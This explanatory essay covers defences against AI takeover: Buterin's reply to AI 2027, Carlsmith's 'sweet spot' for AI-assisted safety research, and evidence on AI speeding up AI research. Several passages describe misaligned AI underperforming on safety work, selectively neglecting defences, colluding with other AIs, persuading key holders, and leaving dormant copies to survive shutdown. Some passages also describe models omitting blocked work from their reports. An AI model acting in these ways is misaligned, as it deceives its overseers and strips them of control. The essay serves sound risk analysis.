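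Buterin links defence to decentralisation because he thinks free societies survive more easily where attack is difficult. He thinks Switzerland's mountains are part of the reason it can leave so much power to its cantons. Where attack is easy, people may accept a strong protector who never gives up power. A defence that put everyone under one protector's control could therefore replace one risk of takeover with another.

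Buterin's essay covers defence against physical attack, disease, hacking and manipulation. He distinguishes hacking from manipulation by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who empties a stranger's account is an attacker, but people often disagree about who is spreading misinformation. For physical defence, he stresses ordinary supplies more than weapons, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from supply chains collapsing.

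Some defences make an attack more tempting, as a missile shield can. Stored food and clean air mostly avoid this problem. Shifting the balance towards safety has become a fairly conventional aim, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it among its goals, often by building AI systems that specialise in defence. Practice is far behind, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to make society more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested".

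### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories until people get in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. The weapons spread quietly to almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

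In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepts most of the story for the sake of argument and disputes the ending. His argument has three premises:

1. Takeover stories like this one assume that the leading AI becomes vastly more powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are.
2. Technologies already in development would block the quick, clean victory that the stories describe.
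3. The same progress that makes the attacker strong would make these defences available in time.

To support the first premise, he points to the scenario's own timeline, which includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. It would be strange if people who could cure these had no better protection from infection a year later than they have today.

Buterin expects a full biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever people do, and he doesn't conclude that they would win. But he thinks an AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if the attack would probably fail, even in part.

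Suppose such an AI values its present position at 30% of what total control would be worth to it, and would lose everything in a failed attack. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 30%. Defences that cut this chance from 90% to 20% would deter it, even though a 20% chance of takeover is terrible. They wouldn't deter an AI that expected its developers to delete it soon, or one that wrongly believed its chance was still above 30%.

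*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence might not work on a rogue AI at all, because it may not care about sanctions or retaliation. This is a good objection to threats of punishment, but Buterin's kind of deterrence only requires the AI to care whether its plan works.

### What the defences would do to an epidemic

Buterin's main example is an airborne disease. His rough guesses are that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests with immediate results, so that people know to quarantine, could cut it by 3, and a simple boost to the immune defences of the airways could cut it by 1.5. Multiplied together, these make 18, and he puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20.

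If each carrier would normally infect *R*₀ other people, and the measures cut transmission by factors *a*, *b* and *c*, each carrier infects

*R* = *R*₀ / (*a* × *b* × *c*).

If each carrier of a disease infects ten others, clean air and testing alone would cut *R* 12-fold, from 10 to about 0.83. Without these defences, 1,000 infections lead to 10,000 new ones in the next round, then 100,000, and a billion in the sixth round. With them, 1,000 infections lead to 833, then 694, and the outbreak dies out after about 6,000 people have caught the disease.

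When *R* is 0.83, each person the attacker infects directly leads to only five further cases. To reach eight billion people, the attacker would have to infect about 1.3 billion directly, which it could hardly do unnoticed from a dozen cities.

Buterin says his combined cut in transmission would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. That is true only in the upper part of his range. If a person with measles infects twelve others, an 18-fold cut lowers that number to 0.67, but a 10-fold cut lowers it only to 1.2, and the disease still spreads.

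The factors multiply only if each measure removes the same share of the infections that the others leave behind. Clean air and quarantine probably don't. Both mainly prevent infections in offices, schools and trains, and neither does much for a family sharing a small flat. Suppose that nine of a carrier's ten infections happen in shared buildings and one happens at home, and that neither measure affects the one at home:

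| Defences | Infections in shared buildings | Infections at home | Total per carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean air | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tests and quarantine | 2.33 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Both | 0.39 | 1 | 1.39 |

Each measure achieves the factor Buterin gives it, 4 for air and 3 for testing, but together they cut transmission about 7-fold instead of 12-fold, and the epidemic grows. The immune boost would also work at home, so adding it raises the cut to 11-fold and lowers the reproduction number to 0.93. That cut is still within Buterin's range but leaves almost no margin. An outbreak of 1,000 people would reach about 13,500, compared with 2,250 if the full factor of 18 applied.

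Uneven coverage makes these defences less effective. If a tenth of the population lives in places without them and mostly meets other people from those places, a carrier there may still infect nearly ten others, even if the country is well protected on average. But slowing an epidemic also gives people time to make vaccines, which the multiplication doesn't include.

An intelligent attacker would also choose a pathogen that avoids the defences. Buterin thinks machines that read all the genetic material in the environment would notice even biological agents that are harmless until someone combines them. He concedes that his biological argument doesn't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones, though he doubts either would give an AI a sudden, clean victory. The second premise is therefore plausible for the attack in *AI 2027*, provided the equipment is in nearly every building.

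### Whether the defences would arrive in time

Buterin considers short timelines the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay. In *d/acc* (2025), he describes critics who expect AGI within three years and an AI far beyond human ability three years after that, whereas his programme would suit a world with fifty years to prepare. At today's pace, cleaning the air in most buildings, one of its defences, could easily take more than six years.

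His answer relies on the third premise. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install some lamps, sensors and filters in people's buildings. He is right that a scenario in which only one side builds rapidly must explain why. But his argument makes defence depend on a second AI that is nearly as capable as the attacker and is on people's side.

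Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, imagines that the leading companies would merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, so that misaligned AIs would make nearly all the new technology and could sabotage whatever might stop them. He thinks even a trustworthy AI six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI would find a strategy that the weaker one had missed. Tom Davidson, in the same discussion, considers a six-month delay tolerable, because building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would both take years.

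The value of a six-month lead depends on how AI progress accelerates. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, whereas faster-than-exponential growth widens the leader's advantage. If capability doubles every six months, an AI six months behind always has half the leader's capability. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same delay leaves it with 1/64. Buterin's worst case is a single discovery, such as a way to make computing a hundred times more powerful, that its owner can immediately use to find all the other discoveries.

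Close competition between AI developers would help. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which two rivals are only a month behind the leader. It starts from the real race at the beginning of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead. However, Lukas Finnveden objects in Kokotajlo's discussion that all the leading AIs could be misaligned and might cooperate to overthrow people and divide the gains. Davidson replies that one of them might do better by exposing the rest, because people can offer it a deal and use courts and contracts to make their promises credible. Finnveden would like people to try this but doubts that they would offer enough.

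Misaligned AIs might also hold back defences without openly refusing to build them. Kokotajlo expects they could run many impressive protective projects and neglect only the ones that would work. Davidson suggests asking human experts to list the fifty most promising defences independently and comparing their list with the AI's, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. This check should work well for defences people already understand, such as air filters, but badly for those only a superhuman AI could have invented. This is a strong reason to develop defences while people can still judge them.

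People may not do so, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, asks in the same discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before such delusions appeared. He adds that even Covid-19 didn't lead to massive investment in fast defences against the next pandemic.

Part of the reason is that the benefits go mostly to other people. Suppose a shop owner could install a lamp for $1,000. It would save the owner $300 in sick days and customers and neighbours $3,000. The lamp would save far more than it costs overall, but the owner won't buy it. Economists call things like this public goods, and governments usually pay for them through taxes.

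Buterin prefers methods that leave less power with officials. One is quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred $1 donations receives (100 × √1)², or $10,000, while a project with one $100 donation receives $100. A central fund pays the difference between this amount and the donations, as far as its money allows. The rule rewards broad support, but Buterin admits that it tends to become a popularity contest in which useful work behind the scenes gets nothing. Air filters and secure software libraries are this kind of work, so they could miss out on funding.

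He would also like governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless several international bodies renew their permission every week. The cut would give the world time to prepare, and he expects a year of emergency effort to achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. He calls the measure temporary, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

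### Defenders who have to obey the law

Attackers have an advantage when a defence requires action against somebody else's AI. Barten and Martin point out that a defensive AI that does what its users want must stay within the law, because courts can hold those users responsible. An attacking AI can copy itself onto any server it breaks into, steal money and pay people to work for it. If a bank traces an attack to a hijacked university computer, the bank's AI can block that computer, but it usually can't legally break in and delete the attacking AI.

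A defensive AI's freedom to act depends on who runs it. Barten and Martin compare AIs run by a private security company, a police force, an army and a secret service, as well as an AI that carries out the functions of the state. Police can act only within their own country and only once someone has broken a law, so an AI that gained power by persuasion alone might never give them grounds to stop it. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but the other country may treat this as an act of war. An AI that ran the state would have the most freedom, but would also be the most dangerous if misaligned.

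Barten and Martin also estimate the offence–defence balance in each field. They call the estimates speculative:

| Field | Balance now | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours offence | Designing new pathogens quickly | Rapid detection, countermeasures made in many places |
| Computer security | Moderately favours offence | Finding and exploiting flaws, copying itself | Verified software, automatic patching |
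| Information, society as a whole | Unclear, perhaps favours offence | Propaganda on a huge scale | Checking claims, supporting decisions |
| Information, individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to each person's weaknesses | Personal advisers that detect manipulation |
| Physical defence | Depends on the context | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, faster response, stronger infrastructure |
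| Positions in the economy | Uncertain | Earning or stealing resources | Occupying profitable markets first |

The law restricts defenders more than attackers in several of these fields. Trustworthy AI systems could occupy the markets where a hostile one might earn money, but they couldn't crowd it out of theft without breaking the law. In biology, an attacker could release a virus without legal approval or public acceptance. A vaccine that spread from person to person could protect a population very quickly, but Barten and Martin are unsure whether it would be legal or whether people would accept it.

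Defenders have legal advantages too. They can hire people openly, speak to the public and call on the authorities for help. Governments can give them wider powers in an emergency, although Barten and Martin warn that looser rules for defensive AI could threaten citizens.

The asymmetry barely affects hardening, because people mostly do it to their own property. A school can clean its air and a company can repair its servers without an enemy's permission. The law can encourage this. Buterin suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every data centre and laboratory a reason to improve its security.

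### Defences that an attacker could capture

A powerful defence can become a weapon if an attacker gains control of it. In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin writes that defenders should do more to protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less to hunt attackers. A worldwide surveillance system might catch people building dangerous weapons, but an AI that broke into it could watch everyone and direct the police. Air filters in a school carry less of this risk, because an AI that broke into them could only switch them off.

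Local control limits the damage from each failure. If one system protects a whole country and an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing it, there is a 5% chance of losing everything. If a thousand towns run separate systems, each with a 20% chance of falling, the attacker can expect to capture about 200 of them but has practically no chance of capturing them all. This works only if the systems are different, because if every town buys the same software from the same company, an attack that captures one town's system could capture them all.

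Defences can be captured without hacking, since the people in charge of them may be the danger. Those people may also be wrong. Buterin recalls that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid-19 spreads through the air, and that this held back everyone who relied on its advice.

Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone invulnerable. Buterin makes a similar concession in his 2023 essay, since he doesn't want a world in which everyone has to wear body armour. Kokotajlo thinks armour also won't be enough against AI far beyond human ability, so the most powerful systems themselves have to be trustworthy.

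In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that cautious people could protect the world, even with well-behaved AGIs of their own, if careless people could release out-of-control ones. Seth Herd, who says that Byrnes reached conclusions similar to his own by a somewhat different route, proposes a remedy in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* He hopes that whoever controls the first AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building more, use the AGI to enforce it, and share the benefits so that other governments agree.

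An enforced moratorium would deal with a danger that hardening can't remove, because even a well-defended world may eventually be taken over if anyone can release an AGI at any time. But it is also the most centralised defence. If the enforcing AGI is misaligned, or if its owners decide to keep their power, the moratorium would itself amount to a takeover. Herd himself fears that a sociopath could get hold of such power and create a permanent dystopia.

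Better design could reduce this danger somewhat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests surveillance by AI monitors that report only large-scale threats and have their memories wiped, so that officials can't browse the surveillance data. This would protect people from government snooping, but it would do much less against an attacker who could rewrite the monitors.

Byrnes's doubt is most convincing for defences that require cautious people to find and stop every dangerous AGI. It is less convincing for defences already in place when one appears, though these must be able to withstand repeated attacks.

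### What could work against a much stronger system

Abram Demski, in the discussion of Buterin's reply, argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have a better plan than any that people can describe, so blocking the plans they can describe does little to show that defences would stop a takeover. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that relying on defence may be hopeless if some future technologies are much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that past attempts to build an impermeable defence against such weapons failed despite heavy investment.

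This is a serious problem for any list of countermeasures to particular attacks, but less so for defences that deny an AI something every takeover plan needs. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists five things an AI would need to operate across the world: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. He argues that people don't have to outsmart the AI if they protect these with physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

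A power station, for example, could have a hand-operated switch that is not connected to any computer. A military robot could have hardware that accepts only commands signed with a secret key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer making a trillion trillion guesses per second would need about 11 million years to try them all.

An intelligent attacker would look for a mistake in the hardware or a weakness in the encryption, or persuade whoever holds the key, rather than guess. Gruetzemacher builds on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at the RAND Corporation, who want to close the technical routes so that even a superintelligent AI has to rely on methods with a real chance of failure or discovery, such as persuading people. This would force the AI to take risks, though a takeover would still be possible. It might also let people regain control, with enormous losses,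 where they otherwise couldn't.

Hardening also makes it easier for governments to act. A leader may refuse to shut down the power grid to stop an AI if hospitals would fail and cities would run out of food within days. Stored food, spare medicines and backup power would make a shutdown less harmful, though still awful. Gruetzemacher warns that a shutdown alone may not be enough, because the AI could leave dormant copies of itself that start again when the power returns.

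The defences differ mainly in whether they still work when the attacker is much more intelligent than the defender:

| Defence | Needs a defender about as capable as the attacker? | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | No | Poison, drones, diseases that spread by touch |
| Switches that only people can operate | No | Deceiving or overpowering the staff |
| Verified software in essential machines | No, once it is finished | A wrong specification, faulty hardware, a dishonest employee |
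| Stores of food and medicine | No | A conflict that outlasts them |
| Spotting intruders in a network | Mostly | Behaviour that looks normal to a weaker system |
| AI advisers against manipulation | Mostly | Arguments the adviser can't see through, or an adviser that is misaligned |
| Cures for newly invented weapons | Yes | Weapons that appear faster than the cures |
| Defence against an army of robots | Yes | A larger or better army |

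In computer security, Lohn notes the common view that the best attackers can breach any target given enough time, which suggests that expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders. But he also expects that the more systems defenders can prove secure, the fewer routes even a superhuman attacker will have. Buterin argues that if superintelligence is as capable as *AI 2027* supposes, millions of superintelligent AIs should be able to write secure code for the machines that keep people alive. But *Superintelligence Strategy* finds that some older infrastructure goes without patches for years or even decades.

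Persuasion is harder to defend against, since no law of physics prevents an AI from being convincing. Buterin wants everyone to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and checks what other systems tell them. He thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, officials and certain programmers if time is short. An adviser somewhat weaker than the persuading AI could catch many false claims, because checking a claim is often easier than inventing one. It would have more trouble with an argument that used only true facts to recommend a disastrous decision. Kokotajlo objects that in his scenario nobody has a trustworthy adviser of nearly the same ability, so the decision-makers would have to rely on the AI that is deceiving them.

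The first four defences in the table could plausibly obstruct a system far stronger than its makers, but the last four are not plausible without an ally of similar strength. Even the first four require that some people are still able to use them. Buterin assumes in his argument that the attacker doesn't already control the local forces responsible for physical security, can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and hasn't persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves.

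In Kokotajlo's scenario, these conditions fail before any weapon appears, because the company and the government trust the misaligned AI and let it build their robots. He argues that a power grid that no AI can hack would not be enough to protect France, which would also have to defeat an army built by the combined industries of the United States and China. Clean air and secure software offer good protection against an AI that has escaped from a laboratory and has to fight for power, but much less against one that governments have already put in charge of their armies.

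## Whether intermediate AI makes the development of AGI safer or more dangerous

Defences against takeover would matter less if developers could make sure AGI was aligned. Intermediate AI helps with alignment research, but it also brings AGI closer. It could therefore raise or lower *m*, the chance of an attempted takeover once AGI arrives.

### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

In the essay *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three factors that determine whether people can develop more capable AI safely. These are safety progress (the ability to make new systems safe), risk evaluation (the ability to measure and forecast how dangerous a system is) and capability restraint (the ability to hold back when further development would be too dangerous). A company with excellent risk evaluation but no capability restraint would still build a model that it knew was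 dangerous.

AI can strengthen all three. It can run experiments on why models deceive their users, design tests for dangerous abilities, and help rival governments find a deal that each can verify. Safe systems can help make the next ones safe, which Carlsmith calls the AI safety feedback loop. This loop competes with the AI capabilities feedback loop, in which better AI helps developers build even better AI. If AI does most of the capabilities research while safety research has to wait for human researchers, who are scarce and work slowly, Carlsmith expects disaster unless safety turns out to be fairly easy or developers hold back a great deal.

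He places much of his hope in a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI is strong enough to improve the three factors radically but too weak to disempower humanity. The top of the range depends on both the AI and people's precautions. For example, hardening the world's software raises it, because an AI then needs more ability to take over. The bottom may differ between tasks, since AI might be able to help with treaties before it can do original safety research.

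Above the sweet spot, people have to rely on the AI choosing not to take over, so its goals have to be right. Carlsmith thinks developers who build superintelligence would eventually have to enter this region, though he points out that nobody has to build it.

### When both kinds of research speed up

A simple calculation shows how the two loops compete. Suppose that developers would reach AGI in *T* months without help from AI. If AI multiplies the pace of capabilities research by *c*, only *T*/*c* months remain. If it also multiplies the pace of safety research by *s*, the safety work done in that time is

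*W* = *T* × *s* / *c*,

measured in months of work at the normal speed.

Let *T* be 24 months, and let AI triple the pace of capabilities research. Eight months then remain:

| Speed of safety research | Safety work done before AGI |
|---|---|
| Normal | 8 months' worth |
| Twofold | 16 months' worth |
| Threefold | 24 months' worth |
| Fourfold | 32 months' worth |

Even if AI doubled the speed of safety research, researchers would get a third less done than if nobody had used AI. They would get more done only if *s* were greater than *c*.

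People may have to do some of the safety work themselves, such as deciding whether the results justify using a new model. If they do a quarter of the work at normal speed and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.25 + 0.75/10), or about 3.1. If they have to do half, the speed-up can't exceed 2, however fast the AI is.

Carlsmith also worries that AI will be able to automate capabilities research much earlier than safety research. If the fourfold speed-up of safety research begins only halfway through the eight months, researchers complete 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 months' worth of work instead of 32, which is less than they would have completed without AI.

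The same arithmetic explains why Carlsmith is inclined to save restraint for the sweet spot, if people can manage only a little of it. A four-month delay in capabilities research yields four months' worth of safety work if it happens before AI can help, but 16 months' worth if it happens once AI has quadrupled the pace of safety work. He doesn't consider this decisive, because early pauses might give governments practice and make later ones easier. He also accepts that people have good reason to distrust anyone who plans to race ahead and stop just before AI becomes too dangerous.

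### Getting good safety work out of an AI

Carlsmith takes three objections most seriously. People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety work is good. An AI that seeks power may deliberately do this work badly. And an AI capable enough to help with it may already be capable enough to take over.

Checking matters because developers train AI by rewarding whatever passes their checks. Carlsmith's follow-up essay on automating alignment research, which aims to give AI the goals its developers intend, gives the example of a model that cheats on the tests for a program it has written. There are no such tests for an argument that some future AI will be trustworthy, and human experts disagree about which existing research of this sort is good.

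Carlsmith replies that people can check some kinds of alignment research much better than others. If an AI proposes a training method that should make models lie less, researchers can test whether it does, and software can check a mathematical proof. It is harder to check answers to conceptual questions, such as whether an AI that behaves well while it is weak will still do so once it could seize power. Carlsmith proposes having AI do a huge amount of the checkable work first, then using the results to develop better ways of judging the rest.

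He adds that the AI only has to match top human experts. If people could have solved the problem alone, they must be able to recognise a good solution. The comparison isn't perfect, because researchers usually have reason to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying but may lack such evidence about an AI.

The plan is persuasive for the work that can be checked, but that work is less certain to settle the conceptual questions. Nobody can safely run the most relevant experiment, which is to give an AI the chance to take over and see whether it does.

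Deliberate underperformance makes matters worse. A misaligned AI might do excellent work on capabilities and poor work on safety, because successful safety research would frustrate its goals. That would lower *s* and leave *c* unchanged. Better checks help, since they can catch a false proof whether or not the error was deliberate, but they can't reveal a good idea the AI withheld. More hopefully, Carlsmith points out that an AI as good as a top human researcher won't necessarily have hidden goals, so developers may be able to get safety research from systems with no motive to sabotage it.

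### The weak-system dilemma

Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning something an AI could do that is weak enough to be safe but powerful enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. Nobody had named such an act.

Carlsmith calls this sort of position a "no sweet spot view", and adds that AI might be able to disempower humanity before it can help much. By his understanding, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, want people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. That would probably require a long worldwide pause.

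One answer, which Carlsmith takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that no single act has to save the world. Suppose AI helps people adopt fifty measures, such as better tests and more secure data centres, and each removes 3% of the remaining risk. Together they would cut the risk to about 22% of its original level (0.97⁵⁰). None of the AIs involved would need to be powerful enough to stop every other AGI.

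But the measures have to cover every source of the risk. If half of it comes from a careless company that ignores all fifty, the total falls only to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22, or 61% of its original level. Yudkowsky's demand concerns this company, which many small improvements elsewhere won't stop. Something that could stop it permanently, such as a worldwide moratorium enforced by AI, may well need a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

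The AI of 2026 is a partial test of the dilemma. It proves important theorems, finds hundreds of software flaws and speeds up AI research, and it hasn't disempowered anyone. AI can therefore be extremely useful for serious intellectual work without taking over the world, which counts against the idea that any extremely useful system would have the power to do so.

It doesn't show that such systems can do the hardest safety research. In Anthropic's biology exercise, Mythos 5.2 saved experts a lot of time, but its ideas were weak. If the same is true in alignment, AI will speed up experiments long before it can supply the new ideas conceptual research needs. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible for a single act that would protect the world from every later AGI, but much less convincing as a reason to expect no help from weaker systems.

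### How much AI has sped up capabilities research

The best evidence about *c* comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its team spent 11 weeks on the work, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

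At that pace, 24 months shrink to 12, and safety research has to double its speed to keep up. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, so about 8 to 22 months could remain. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is.

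*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread of short posts begun in 2024, offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have made the same improvement later. If so, its progress should continue at the new pace rather than keep accelerating.

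This fits the public data well. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. The disagreement is about what sustains the pace now, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would imply a far larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each normally accounts for half of the progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

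Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, rising to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

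If this is roughly right, safety research that needs little computing power could speed up more than capabilities research does. Mathematical work on alignment might go several times faster while capabilities research went only twice as fast. Experiments on the largest models would gain less, because they compete with capabilities research for chips, and work that has to wait for human judgement would gain least.

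Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in its amended securities filing of 10 November it said that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

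Such judgements can come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside experts have also found the pace of progress hard to judge. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the pace doubles, as much progress happens during a one-month delay in recognising a danger as used to happen in two months.

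### OpenAI's loss curve

The evidence from OpenAI concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and if the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, then

loss = −average of ln *p*.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) published the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own code. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

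*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that, in METR's analysis of the 13 models since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If a model assigned a probability of 50% to the correct next token, a year at the old rate would raise it to about 51%, and a year at the new rate to about 58%.

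AI may have contributed to this, but the curve alone can't show it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would produce a sudden fall without any help from AI. Another suggestion, from Toby Ord, is that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but doesn't rule it out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of text is small.

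Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. A loss that falls seven times as fast therefore doesn't mean AI is improving seven times as fast. These data support the view that progress has accelerated, but METR's work at Anthropic is better evidence of the cause.

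A model's loss also doesn't show what the model can do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. So a developer could know its next model's loss in advance and still not know whether the model would leave the sweet spot.

### Whether safety research has kept up

The speed of safety research is much harder to measure, because no single number tracks its progress. Tests of successive models provide limited evidence. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's announcement of November 2026, reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, substantially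 reduced these omissions.

Failing to mention a missing file is a small fault in office work, and it may not be meant to deceive. The same kind of omission would matter more in safety research. If an AI runs a hundred tests on its successor and five fail to start, a report that leaves this out makes the successor look safer than the tests have shown.

Two models released about two months apart can't establish a trend. But Pachocki also expects the main current methods of checking models' alignment to become less effective, and models to become more aware when they are being tested (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If Pachocki is right, researchers will need to improve their methods just to know as much about the next model as they do about this one. The evidence suggests that *c* is around 2 at Anthropic, with wide uncertainty, and doesn't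 show that *s* is as high.

### Depending on systems nobody can check or switch off

Developers who use AI to do research faster also come to depend on it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, explains how dependence can lead to passive loss of control even if no system is hostile. Institutions run by AI can become too fast and complicated for people to follow, and institutions that require human checks may lose out to those that don't.

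The same could happen inside an AI company. If AI makes the staff ten times as productive, the company would lose nine weeks' worth of work at their old speed by switching it off for a week to investigate a strange result. Managers will hesitate to do that over a vague suspicion. Once AI has written the training code, designed the tests and interpreted the results for a year or two, the staff may no longer be able to tell which results are strange.

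Carlsmith calls this "harmful delegation" and lists it among his practical worries. Even AI that behaves as people intend can weaken their understanding and leave them less able to control later systems. Delegation can also lower the upper limit of the sweet spot, because an AI needs less power to keep control from people who depend on it too heavily to switch it off.

Companies can limit their dependence on AI if they accept some lost work. A laboratory that practised working without its newest AI for one day in every thirty would lose about 3% of the AI's work, and would regularly test whether it could still manage without it. Preserving the staff's understanding is harder, because it takes time that competitors may spend building the next model.

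### Rivalry and the time for testing

A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to test a model before releasing it. With a six-month lead, it can test for almost six months and still release first. If AI then doubles its rivals' pace, they can close the same gap in ability in three months, which halves the time available for testing.

Amodei hopes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

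Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to stay ahead leads others to race towards superintelligence too. He considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to justify this. Amodei's mechanism is most believable for practices that take little time, such as publishing a risk report. Months of extra testing use up a company's lead, so it has more reason to do the testing if its rivals must do the same.

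### Waiting before using a new model

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on developers to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that METR was then studying how fast his own company was developing AI. His November essay proposed legislation that would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Safety researchers could use the new model in the meantime, as Carlsmith's argument recommends.

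Anthropic has committed itself to 14 days as an experiment. Researchers have used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much time such rules would gain:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all office work |
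| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence |
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

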